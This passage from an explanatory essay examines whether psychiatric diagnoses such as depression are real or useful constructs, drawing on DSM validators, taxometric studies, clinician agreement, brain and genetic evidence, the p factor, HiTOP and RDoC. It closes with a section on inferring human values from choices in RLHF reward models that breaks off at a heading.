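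They also imagine someone alone on a desert island who has hallucinations and delusions. No one is there to classify him, yet he is ill. This is a good answer to the claim that psychiatrists create the suffering by naming it. But it shows only that the hallucinations and delusions exist without a classifier. It doesn't show whether one condition produces them, which is the question in dispute.

Pies and Ruffalo are more convincing when they say that a diagnosis can be informative. If a doctor tells a patient that she is tired because she is depressed, and not because she has a virus, the patient learns that an infection is not the cause and gets some idea of what else to expect. This would be true even if depression were only a cluster of symptoms.

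A symptom network offers another way to avoid a circular explanation. "You are tired because you are depressed" could mean that the patient's other depressive symptoms, such as insomnia and low mood, are making her tired. This explanation needs no condition behind the symptoms, but it depends on the symptoms affecting each other, and evidence for that is still scarce.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Pies and Ruffalo accept that the DSM categories are not natural kinds, and they adopt Zachar's concept of practical kinds instead. This makes their position harder to defend, because a practical kind can be useful even if no single condition underlies it. They make their strongest claims about schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia, whereas Valtonen and Kajanoja used major depression as their example, so both sides could be largely right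 about the disorders they chose.

Valtonen and Kajanoja also accuse DSM-5 of doublethink, because it says that its criteria are meant to point to an underlying disorder but admits elsewhere that they may not pick out a uniform group of patients. These statements are compatible, since the manual can aim to identify an underlying disorder and still fail. But a clinician who tells a patient that an underlying disorder is causing her symptoms assumes that the manual has succeeded.

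### Validity and usefulness

Pies and Ruffalo's proposed tests go back to Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis. Pathologists had found nothing at autopsy to confirm most psychiatric diagnoses, so in 1970 Robins and Guze proposed five other kinds of evidence:

- a clear clinical description
- laboratory studies
- criteria that exclude other disorders
- follow-up of patients over time
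- studies of patients' families

Psychiatrists now call these validators. If several independent validators support the same definition, that is a good reason to think it describes something real. Kendler extended the list to eight, and the DSM-5 committee extended it to 11, as Aftab recounts in *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, an essay for his newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins.

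The validators often conflict, and psychiatrists have no accepted way of weighting them. For example, family studies might support a definition of schizophrenia broad enough to include eccentric relatives who never become psychotic, while follow-up studies might support a narrow definition that covers only people who deteriorate. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* argues that choices like this one require value judgments. A realist can accept that, because an inherited vulnerability and a deteriorating course could both be real, and the committee would be choosing which of them to call schizophrenia.

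Some philosophers would rather judge diagnoses by their usefulness. Miriam Solomon proposed in 2022 that psychiatrists should consider "utilitators", which include the traditional validators and every other way a category can help. In *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, Nicholas Zautra notes that rival research programmes each have their own standard of validity. Network researchers and researchers who look for dimensions, for example, disagree even about what they are classifying. He suggests usefulness as a provisional common standard, since every programme should want to predict how patients will fare and which treatments will help them.

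There is a strong argument for instrumentalism as a working policy. Psychiatrists have to make treatment decisions now, and a diagnosis that improves those decisions is worth having whether or not it refers to anything. The need for prediction also limits which diagnoses count as useful. Aftab observes that a category can't be useful for most clinical purposes unless it carries some predictive information, so usefulness and validity overlap.

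Nassir Ghaemi and Ruffalo reject this policy in *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, published in Psychiatric Times. They equate validity with truth and say that only a few diagnoses, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, satisfy the classic validators reasonably well. They point out that psychiatrists found it useful for much of the twentieth century to regard homosexuality as a mental illness, even though this was false.

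The example shows that usefulness isn't enough, but it also counts against relying on their validators. Sexual orientation is usually stable over time and runs to some extent in families, so it would do fairly well on two of them. It is a real characteristic, but calling it an illness was a mistake. Studies of families or outcomes could not have corrected that mistake without a judgment about harm, which is why Tsou includes harm in his definition of a disorder.

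An instrumentalist still has to check whether a theory fits the observations. By 2022 Kendler was defending an instrumentalist approach to the DSM, and Aftab replied in *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy*. He distinguishes two readings of the manual. On the stronger reading, each diagnosis corresponds to a separate hidden entity. Aftab argues that research on symptoms, genes and brains contradicts this, so it would also fail van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy. On the weaker reading, some unspecified processes produce recognizable groups of symptoms. This is probably true, but it is so vague about the hidden processes that realists and instrumentalists have almost nothing to disagree about.

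Aftab also warns against treating all useful fictions alike. Newton's absolute space doesn't exist, but engineers can assume it and get nearly correct answers, and physicists know when the assumption will fail. Psychiatrists who treat major depression as a separate entity have no comparable theory for predicting when doing so will mislead them.

### Plans for the next manual

*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes five papers on the manual's future that the American Psychiatric Association published in January 2026. A committee under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo, which began work in May 2024, proposes assessing patients in four parts: their circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and features such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. A clinician who knew little about a patient could record a broad diagnosis such as psychosis and make it more specific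 later. KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that the association plans an online manual that it can update easily, but has not set a strict timeline. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) reported that "Scientific" will replace "Statistical" in the manual's name.

According to Aftab's account of the papers, the committee accepts that the DSM's constructs are not natural kinds and defends categories on practical grounds, because clinicians have to choose among a limited number of options. This is close to Zachar's position. But the committee also wants to end the manual's official neutrality about causes. Oquendo described this neutrality as the subject of perhaps the most salient criticism of the DSM.

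Listing causes beside a diagnosis would not explain the diagnosis. One of the papers describes a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. Her clinician would also record her low income, abuse in childhood and an overreactive amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. These facts could help in planning her care, but would not by themselves show which of them caused which disorder, or whether she has three conditions or one.

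Biological measures could eventually change the diagnostic categories. The committee found that no biological marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease. One candidate is a blood test for inflammation. About 27 per cent of patients with depression have raised levels, and they may respond better to certain other antidepressants than to SSRIs. If further studies confirm this, doctors might separate an inflammatory illness from the rest of depression, as they once separated paresis from insanity. In Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry*, a member of the committee until August 2026 cautions that researchers' understanding of the biology is still slowly evolving.

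In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that the committee has again avoided asking whether the diagnoses are real. They say that researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses, that DSM-III listed 292, and that the other 278 were therefore invalid. This doesn't follow, because a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be valid. They are more convincing when they complain that later editions kept most of these diagnoses without good evidence.

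Ruffalo would rank the manual's diagnoses by how much evidence supports them. Aftab, who is much more comfortable with practical categories, makes a similar proposal. He notes that schizophrenia has far better support than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis, but that the manual doesn't show this difference. So realists and pragmatists can agree on at least one reform. *The DSM needs more than revision* proposes a more radical change, in which clinicians would use broad categories only to begin an assessment and would then concentrate on the patient's circumstances and needs.

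### Training computers on diagnoses

Some researchers hope that machine learning will make psychiatric diagnosis more objective. In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as brain scans marked "depressed" or "healthy", to predict the label of a new scan. Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, describes a model that distinguished the scans of people with major depression from those of healthy people with 79 to 83 per cent accuracy. She argues that such results don't validate the diagnosis, because a psychiatrist supplied the labels using the DSM criteria.

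Dropsy illustrates her argument. A program trained on photographs of eighteenth-century patients could learn to recognize dropsy almost perfectly from their swollen legs, but its accuracy would not be evidence that dropsy was one disease. An accuracy of 80 per cent on balanced groups does show that the two groups' brain scans differ, but the difference might come from medication or poor sleep.

Van Oosterzee also claims that a program trained on DSM labels can never be more valid than the clinician's judgment, which seems too strong. Suppose that depression is a single real condition and that clinicians misdiagnose 20 per cent of people at random. With enough good data, a program could learn the underlying pattern and diagnose everyone correctly, because random errors have no pattern to learn. It would then agree with the clinicians' labels only 80 per cent of the time. A program that imperfectly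 imitated an arbitrary category could have the same score, so researchers couldn't tell the two programs apart by testing them on more of the clinicians' labels. But if clinicians all make the same mistake, the program will learn it too.

Cancer researchers can often do better, because they can check a pathologist's label against what later happens to the patient. Van Oosterzee recommends that psychiatric researchers train programs to predict prognosis or response to treatment instead of diagnosis. A program might predict, for example, whether a patient will still be unwell in six months. Researchers could then check the prediction by examining the patient six months later, whatever they thought depression was.

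## The evidence on psychiatric categories and dimensions

The cutoff for diagnosing depression might separate two kinds of people, as a pregnancy test does, or mark a point on a continuum, as the word "tall" does. Researchers have looked directly for a boundary between kinds. They have also studied whether clinicians agree on diagnoses, whether patients with the same diagnosis resemble each other, and whether those patients' brains and genes differ from other people's.

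### How taxometric analysis looks for a boundary

Paul Meehl, who helped define hypothetical constructs in 1948, later developed taxometric analysis to test whether a latent variable is a category or a continuum. He called a real category a "taxon" and conjectured that vulnerability to schizophrenia was one.

One taxometric procedure, MAXCOV, examines how the covariance of two symptoms changes with a third. Suppose researchers rate people's low mood, guilt and insomnia, then sort them into slices from the best sleepers to the worst. If depressed and healthy people form two groups, and local independence holds within each, then in a slice where a proportion p of people are depressed:

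covariance of mood and guilt = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two groups' average ratings of mood and guilt. Suppose both differences are 2 points. Nearly all the best sleepers are healthy, so the covariance among them is close to zero. It is 0.36 in a slice where 10 per cent of people are depressed, peaks at 1.0 where half are, and falls again among the worst sleepers. If all three symptoms instead depend on one normally distributed continuum, with normally distributed errors, the covariance is the same in every slice.

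Five factors and six types can produce the same overall correlations but different patterns across slices, so the slices contain information that the overall correlations lack.

Skewed ratings can also produce a peak, and researchers used to judge the curves by eye. In 2007 Ruscio and colleagues introduced a safer method. The researcher simulates two sets of data that resemble the real one, the first from two groups and the second from a continuum, and measures how far the real curve lies from each simulated curve:

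CCFI = distance from the continuum curve / (distance from the continuum curve + distance from the two-group curve)

The Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI) measures whether the data fit a continuum or two groups better. If the observed curve is 0.02 from the curve simulated for a continuum and 0.06 from the curve simulated for two groups, the index is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum, values above 0.55 favour two groups, and researchers treat anything between as undecided. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports an index of 0.316 for a lack of guilt and empathy, which favours a continuum.

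### What the searches found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. About 76 per cent of the findings clearly favoured a continuum, 17 per cent clearly favoured two groups, and the rest were ambiguous. Mood disorders, anxiety disorders and ordinary personality traits all appeared continuous, and none of the 17 areas of research clearly favoured categories. The average index was 0.40 overall, 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal variation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

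These results count against the claim that people with depression differ in kind from everyone else. Some studies found a depression taxon, but more did not.

The results depend heavily on the method. Among findings that did not use the index, 58 per cent favoured categories. The contrast is sharpest in research on schizotypy, a set of traits such as magical thinking that may indicate vulnerability to schizophrenia. In that research, 29 of the 33 findings that did not use the index favoured Meehl's conjecture, compared with only one of the 11 that used it.

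Haslam and colleagues identified six psychological variables that might be categorical: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. To qualify, a variable needed categorical findings from at least two research groups and more findings for a category than against it. This was a low standard, as most of the six had only two categorical findings, and paedophilia had four findings for a category and three against. Haslam and colleagues speculate that learning may create some of these categories, since most of them involve specific behaviours or preferences. For example, repeated gambling could make someone categorically different from other people even if they were not born that way.

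A shortage of patients in the samples could have made the studies miss rare disorders, but it probably doesn't explain the results. Haslam and colleagues found nearly the same average index in studies of clinical samples, where patients are common (0.40), as in studies of the general population (0.41).

Studies of autism may be biased towards finding a category. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of conditions that begin in childhood. All five studies that tested whether attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a category favoured a continuum, as did both studies of language impairment. All four comparable studies of autism favoured a category, but their samples wholly or partly combined people from different sources, such as autistic children and their unaffected siblings. Combining them leaves out many of the people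 in between.

Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely continuous trait and diagnosed everyone in the top 1 per cent. They drew 1,000 people from the whole population, added 1,000 who had the diagnosis, and ran the taxometric procedures. Over 1,000 repetitions, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, so the procedures wrongly indicated a category every time.

When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew all 2,000 people from the population, the median index was 0.47, with most values between 0.40 and 0.58. The procedures therefore often gave ambiguous results for data that were simulated as continuous. This is less reassuring than the simulations that Haslam and colleagues cite, in which the averaged index was right 99.4 per cent of the time. Combined samples made no clear difference in Haslam and colleagues' meta-analysis, which is also puzzling. Perhaps few studies combined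 samples as drastically as the simulation did. The case for an autism taxon still needs a study of the general population.

Taxometric analysis tests whether a condition is a category or a continuum, not what produces its symptoms. A continuum could come from a common cause, many small causes or a network of weakly linked symptoms. Sudden jumps within one person, like those in Cramer and colleagues' simulation, can also occur when there is a continuum across people.

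### Whether clinicians agree

Before it published DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials to check whether clinicians could apply the criteria consistently. At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. Regier and colleagues reported the agreement in 2013 as kappas, which run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

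| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 per cent of patients, they would agree on 58 per cent of patients by chance. With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on 70 per cent, but the second clinician would confirm only about half of the first clinician's diagnoses of depression.

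This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the diagnosis, but it is little evidence about whether depression exists. Two people guessing a stranger's weight will often disagree about whether it exceeds 80 kilograms, especially if it is close to 80. Clinicians would disagree in the same way if depression were a continuum and some patients fell near the diagnostic cutoff. Patients may also describe their symptoms differently when interviewed a week later. High agreement would not have shown that depression is real either, since clinicians can agree on how to apply an arbitrary definition.

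Clinicians tend to agree more on broad groups of disorders. Aftab's *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* recounts an argument by Kendler and Zachar that clinicians agree more easily that a patient has some anxiety disorder than on which one. Kendler and Zachar also imagined rewinding the last 10,000 years of history and letting civilization develop again. Doctors would probably rediscover diabetes and stroke, but perhaps not the specific disorders in the DSM. Broad groups might be more likely to reappear. However, agreement on them is also easier because there are fewer ways to disagree.

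### Different symptoms under one diagnosis

Fried and Nesse counted 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large American study of treatments for depression. Nearly half of these combinations occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in only 1.8 per cent of the sample.

A single illness can easily produce this much variety, so the variety is not strong evidence against one. Suppose that 3,703 people all have the same disease, and that it gives each of them an independent 70 per cent chance of each of 12 symptoms. The most common combination, all 12 symptoms, would occur in 1.4 per cent of them (0.7¹²), and we would expect about 1,500 different combinations in total.

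Fried and Nesse's finding is therefore compatible with a common cause, but it undermines the assumption that patients with the same diagnosis are alike in ways that matter for treatment. If insomnia and guilt respond to different treatments, a psychiatrist needs to know which of them a patient has, and can't tell from the diagnosis or the total score.

Symptoms also do not separate one diagnosis from another. *Psychiatric comorbidity* (van Loo and Romeijn, 2015) uses interviews with 7,072 Dutch adults about anxiety, depressed mood, insomnia and poor concentration. Each of the 16 possible combinations of these complaints occurred in at least 94 people. A third of the sample had never had any of the complaints for weeks at a time, and 15 per cent had had all four, which was the most common combination among people with at least one.

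Van Loo and Romeijn then invented two disorders. The first required depressed mood and insomnia, and 1,923 people had it. The second required anxiety and poor concentration, and 1,675 people had it. If the two had been unrelated, about 455 people would have had both, but 1,084 did. Next they loosened the second definition so that insomnia could replace poor concentration. People with depressed mood, insomnia and anxiety now had both disorders even if they concentrated well, which added at least 94 cases of overlap.

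The overlap therefore depends partly on the definitions and partly on the people. Loosening the definition changed the overlap only because some people had the extra combination. Van Loo and Romeijn conclude that diagnoses describe something robust, but only relative to conventions that psychiatrists choose. Their data support this for the rate of overlap, but don't show that every set of conventions is equally good. One set might match the causes of the symptoms better than another.

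### How well brain measures identify depression

If depression had one cause in the brain, a scan might detect it. In 2022 Winter and colleagues compared 861 people diagnosed with major depression and 948 healthy people, using several kinds of brain scan. For each kind, they took the measure that differed most between the groups. Even on these measures, the two groups overlapped by 87 to 95 per cent, and a classifier put people in the right group only 54 to 56 per cent of the time. The results hardly changed when the researchers included only patients who were depressed at the time. Social support and childhood maltreatment distinguished the groups much better.

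To test whether combining many weak measures would work better, Winter and colleagues trained about four million machine-learning models on largely the same people in 2024. Average accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 per cent, depending on the type of data, far below the 79 to 83 per cent in the study that van Oosterzee describes. Small samples can produce high accuracy by luck, and journals are more likely to publish high figures than low ones.

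Random errors in diagnosis can't easily explain accuracy this low, because a perfect brain marker would still match most of the diagnoses. But brain scans are too crude to detect a difference in how particular cells communicate, and a marker that exists only in some patients would barely affect the averages. The results count strongly against a large difference in brain structure or activity that all depressed people share, but only weakly against other biological causes.

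The differences researchers do find often aren't specific to one diagnosis. *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders* reports that depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder show correlated patterns of abnormality in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

### Genes that disorders share

Geneticists compare the DNA of people with and without a diagnosis at millions of places where people commonly differ. A single variant usually changes the risk of a disorder very slightly, but researchers can add up the effects of many. The genetic correlation between two disorders measures how much the variants that raise the risk of one also tend to raise the risk of the other. It is 1 if the effects on the two disorders are in the same ratio for every variant, and 0 if they are unrelated on average.

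*Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* cites an analysis of 11 diagnoses in which the 55 genetic correlations averaged 0.28. The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which Kraepelin had separated, was 0.68. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* gives genetic correlations of 0.87 between depression and anxiety and 0.78 between post-traumatic stress disorder and ADHD. It also describes a correlation of 0.68 as a two-thirds overlap in genetic effects. This overstates the overlap if the correlation is interpreted in the usual way, by squaring it, which means that each disorder accounts for 46 per cent of the other's genetic variance.

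A genetic correlation can also understate the overlap between two disorders. Suppose that schizophrenia and another disorder involve the same variants, but half of those variants raise the risk of both while the other half raise one risk and lower the other. The correlation could then be zero. *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* (van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues, 2025) uses MiXeR, a method that estimates how many variants two disorders share, whether or not those variants affect both risks in the same direction.

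The genetic correlations between psychiatric disorders count against the claim that each diagnosis has its own separate causes. Not all brain diseases overlap in this way. Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases, for example, are largely genetically distinct from the psychiatric disorders. But two real conditions can share causes and still be distinct, as lung cancer and heart disease are, although smoking contributes to both.

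Some of the genetic overlap between disorders may not come from shared biology. Clinicians sometimes diagnose schizophrenia in people who have bipolar disorder, which makes the two groups look more genetically alike. Also, if people with one disorder tend to have children with people who have another, the children inherit risks for both, and the disorders become genetically correlated even if no variant affects both. In 2022 Border and colleagues concluded that this inflates many published genetic correlations.

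The largest study of the question so far appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Grotzinger and colleagues analysed 14 disorders with data on more than a million cases. They found five genetic factors:

- compulsive disorders, including anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism and ADHD
- internalizing disorders, including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder
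- substance use disorders

On average, the five factors accounted for about two-thirds of the genetic variance from common variants in each disorder, and the rest was specific to individual disorders. ReachMD's *Unveiling Shared Heritability in Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) also reports the two-thirds figure. This figure applies only to genetic risk, not to all the variation in who becomes ill.

*Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders*, the National Elf Service's commentary on the study, notes that diagnosis by symptoms works in practice but need not reflect the underlying biology. The same is true of the factors, which are latent variables that the researchers inferred from correlations. Which factors emerge also depends on which disorders researchers include. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* describes an earlier model of 11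 disorders that had only four factors. Alcohol use disorder was the only substance use disorder in that model, and it loaded on three of the factors. When Grotzinger and colleagues added disorders involving cannabis, opioids and nicotine, a substance use factor appeared.

If genes acted only through the substance use factor, they would all affect alcohol and opioid problems in the same proportion. The gene ADH1B affects how the body breaks down alcohol, so it should change the risk of alcohol problems much more than the risk of opioid problems. If it does, at least some genetic effects must bypass the factor. A general vulnerability to addiction could still be real, but it would not explain all of the genetic risk.

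### The general factor of psychopathology

People who have had one mental disorder are more likely to have almost any other. In 2014 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that a single dimension, which they called *p* by analogy with *g*, underlies this pattern. They used data on about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly between the ages of 18 and 38. Three factors described the disorders fairly well: internalizing, externalizing (such as addiction and antisocial behaviour) and disordered thought. A model with a general factor described them better. People who scored high on this factor had more impairment in their lives, more mental illness in their families and signs of poorer brain function in early childhood.

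Any set of disorders that all correlate positively has a general factor, so finding one is not surprising in itself. If 11 disorders all correlated at 0.28, the average genetic correlation above, the leading component would account for 35 per cent of their variance ((1 + 10 × 0.28) / 11). *The P-factor and its genomic and neural equivalents* reports that a genetic version of *p* accounted for 20 to 43 per cent of genetic effects across disorders. That is about what we would expect from correlations of this size, whatever caused them.

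A one-factor model can fit perfectly even if no single cause affects every disorder. Suppose there are four disorders, and each pair shares one cause that affects neither of the other two. One cause might link depression with panic, and another panic with alcoholism. If each cause produces a correlation of 0.3, a one-factor model with loadings of about 0.55 reproduces all six correlations exactly. Godfrey Thomson made much the same point about *g*.

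Researchers who accept the factor disagree about what it represents. Some think it is a partly genetic, general liability to mental illness that life events turn into one disorder or another. Others think it is distress, or a lasting tendency to feel negative emotions, either of which could result from many disorders and also make them worse. A third suggestion is that it reflects impairment. The DSM requires distress or impairment for most diagnoses, so people whose lives are going badly more easily qualify for several. The factor might also reflect response style, if some people say yes to questions about almost any complaint.

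Each suggestion has different consequences for realism. If *p* is a liability, it is a common cause of disorders. If it is impairment, it is largely an effect of illness, and reducing it would not prevent anyone from becoming ill. If it is only response style, it is real but unrelated to illness.

Genetic studies provide some evidence that response style is not the full explanation. Researchers can calculate a genetic correlation from two separate groups of patients, so it doesn't depend on one person answering both sets of questions. But a heritable tendency to report complaints could contribute to the correlation where studies rely on self-reports.

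Liability is harder to separate from severity. According to *Heritability and polygenic load for comorbid anxiety and depression*, genes have a stronger influence on having anxiety and depression together than on having either alone. A general liability would explain this, but people with both conditions are also usually more severely ill. Comparing severe with mild depression might show the same pattern.

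Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, argues that the general factor of psychopathology (*p*) is statistically sound and that a genetic basis is at least possible, but says it is very difficult to work out from such data what process produced them. Revelle counts general factors of psychopathology among the hierarchies that he thinks psychologists have wrongly treated as real, and calls factors "convenient fictions". Watts and colleagues (2024) criticized research on *p* more broadly and objected to treating good model fit as evidence that the factor is valid.

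Realists and instrumentalists partly disagree about what needs proving. A *p* score may well predict how someone will fare, which is enough for an instrumentalist. A realist defending *p* as a cause would need evidence such as a treatment that improved many disorders in proportion to their loadings on *p*. Some treatments help with several disorders, as SSRIs do with depression and anxiety, but two closely related disorders are a weak test of a cause that is supposed to underlie all disorders.

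### HiTOP and RDoC

Some researchers want to replace DSM categories with dimensions. The best-developed proposal is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. A consortium builds it from the way symptoms vary together. Narrow groups of symptoms and traits are at the bottom. Broader dimensions are above them, such as distress and fear, which correlate enough to form an internalizing spectrum. The general factor is at the top. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of a diagnosis, and clinicians can add cutoffs when they need to make a decision.

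Aftab, a member of the consortium, cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies whose best model closely resembled HiTOP. But the studies analysed DSM diagnoses, so they could show only how existing categories group together. A survey of 14,762 people avoided this limitation by starting from individual symptoms. Major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder did not emerge as coherent clusters. Instead, low mood, loss of pleasure and worry grouped together in a distress dimension.

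HiTOP's researchers define a latent variable as the variance that its indicators share. Aftab describes it as a statistical proxy that doesn't imply a hidden cause. The shared variance could come from common causes, from symptoms that affect one another, or from both. The familiar diagram of HiTOP is a visual summary of many fitted models, not a single fitted model.

Aftab denies that this makes HiTOP purely instrumentalist. He suggests that it fits structural realism, the view that successful theories correctly describe relations in the world even when they are wrong about unobservable things. On this view, the tendency of worry and low mood to occur together is real, and the distress dimension describes it. This is close to Dennett's idea of a real pattern. The structural realist interpretation seems the most defensible given the evidence so far, but it doesn't explain a patient's symptoms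 to a clinician, because if distress is only what low mood and worry have in common, it can't cause the patient to worry.

The restraint is also hard to maintain in practice. HiTOP's supporters argue that its dimensions have more coherent genetics than DSM diagnoses and are more strongly associated with biological measures. Such findings would be a reason to suspect that at least some dimensions reflect shared causes. Item-by-item tests could show whether each dimension acts as a unit.

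HiTOP depends on its questionnaires measuring the same thing in different people. Aftab gives the example of a history of trouble with the law, which can count as an indicator of antagonistic traits. If the police stop members of one racial group more often, people in that group will have more legal trouble than others with the same level of the trait. Race then affects the indicator directly, which the structural interpretation rules out.

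Around 2010, the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funds much of the world's psychiatric research, began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project. RDoC organises research around functions such as responding to threat, seeking reward and remembering, rather than around diagnoses. Researchers study each function at several levels, including genes, brain circuits, behaviour and what people report. A study of responses to threat might therefore include people with panic disorder, people with depression and people with no diagnosis.

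HiTOP groups complaints that occur together, while RDoC is a framework for studying which mechanisms go wrong. RDoC's constructs have more of what MacCorquodale and Meehl called surplus meaning. If no brain system corresponded to "response to threat", that construct would fail, but HiTOP's fear dimension could still describe symptoms accurately. RDoC is therefore easier to refute in principle, but it is also further from clinical use because psychiatrists still have few usable biological markers. The two projects could help each other if HiTOP's dimensions turned out to be better targets for biological research than DSM diagnoses.

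### What high blood pressure shows

A condition can be continuous and still be real. In the 1950s, two British physicians, Robert Platt and George Pickering, disagreed about whether people with high blood pressure had a distinct disease. Platt thought they did, while Pickering thought they were only the upper end of a smooth range. Pickering's view prevailed, but this didn't lead people to doubt that blood pressure was real. High blood pressure damages arteries and causes strokes, and doctors choose a treatment threshold by weighing those risks against the costs and side effects of the drugs.

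Toffalini and colleagues make a similar argument about ADHD. Children's difficulties increase steadily with their symptoms, and there is no symptom level at which the difficulties suddenly begin. A school still has to decide who gets extra help, and it can reasonably set the threshold at the level where the help does enough good.

Blood pressure is real even though it varies continuously, so the lack of a boundary between people with and without a psychiatric condition doesn't show that the condition is unreal. A continuous range can also include cases with different causes. Most people have high blood pressure because many small influences add up, but a few have it because of an adrenal gland tumour, and removing the tumour may cure them. Their readings overlap with other patients' readings, so an analysis of readings alone would miss them. A continuum of depression scores could likewise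 include some patients with a distinct disease, such as the inflammatory illness that some researchers suspect.

Doctors can measure blood pressure separately from its effects, with a cuff or a tube in an artery, but no instrument measures depression separately from its symptoms. Drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways, by relaxing the arteries or by removing fluid, all reduce the risk of stroke, which is good evidence that the pressure itself causes the damage. Treatments for depression that work in different ways have not yet shown a similar common effect on its symptoms. The comparison therefore shows that depression could be a real quantity without a natural cutoff, and also what kind of evidence would establish that it is one.

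## Human values as a hidden variable inferred from choices

Companies that build chatbots want them to give answers that people value, but no instrument measures how much a person values an answer. Developers can observe only which answer a person picks over another. AI researchers therefore treat value as a latent variable and infer it from choices, much as psychologists infer ability from test answers. They represent it with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. That number might represent how much people valued the outcome before anyone asked them, or it might only be a device for predicting their choices.

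### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that accounts for these choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the Bradley-Terry model as the standard way to get from choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then:

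P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards predict that raters will split evenly. A difference of 1.1 in A's favour predicts that they will choose A 75 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2.2 predicts 90 per cent. The developer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

The model can fail to fit the raters' choices. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the two differences in reward add up to about 2.2, so the model predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C. If only 75 per cent do, no set of rewards matches all three results.

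Predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions. Rewards of 5 and 3.9 predict the same choices as −10 and −11.1, so comparisons can't show whether a rater found both answers excellent or both dreadful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the rewards for just one prompt also leaves every prediction unchanged. So if a poem and a recipe answer different prompts, scores of 5 for the poem and 3 for the recipe don't mean that raters valued the poem more.

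The Rasch model of test answers has the same form, with a person's ability and an item's difficulty in place of the two rewards. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) describes it as a special case of a Bradley-Terry model in which people compete only against items. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) reports that Andrich derived Bradley-Terry from Rasch in 1978. If two people try the same item and exactly one gets it right, the person whose ability is higher by 1.1 has a 75 per cent chance of being the one who did, however hard the item is. Like the Rasch model, a Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly even if raters chose by tossing coins.

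Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers in the right order. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for choosing between a safe answer and one that could turn out very well or very badly, since that choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

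Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions. For example, an algorithm can take a record of someone's driving and infer a reward function that would explain it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. One is to learn what people prefer, which requires the reward function to match their preferences. The other is to have a machine imitate an expert, which can work even if the reward function doesn't match the expert's intentions.

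Engineers can be instrumentalists about reward functions, but only up to a point. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that the reason to infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour is that the machine may have to act in an unfamiliar environment. A reward function that only summarized the old behaviour could be a poor guide there.

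### Good predictions and wrong values

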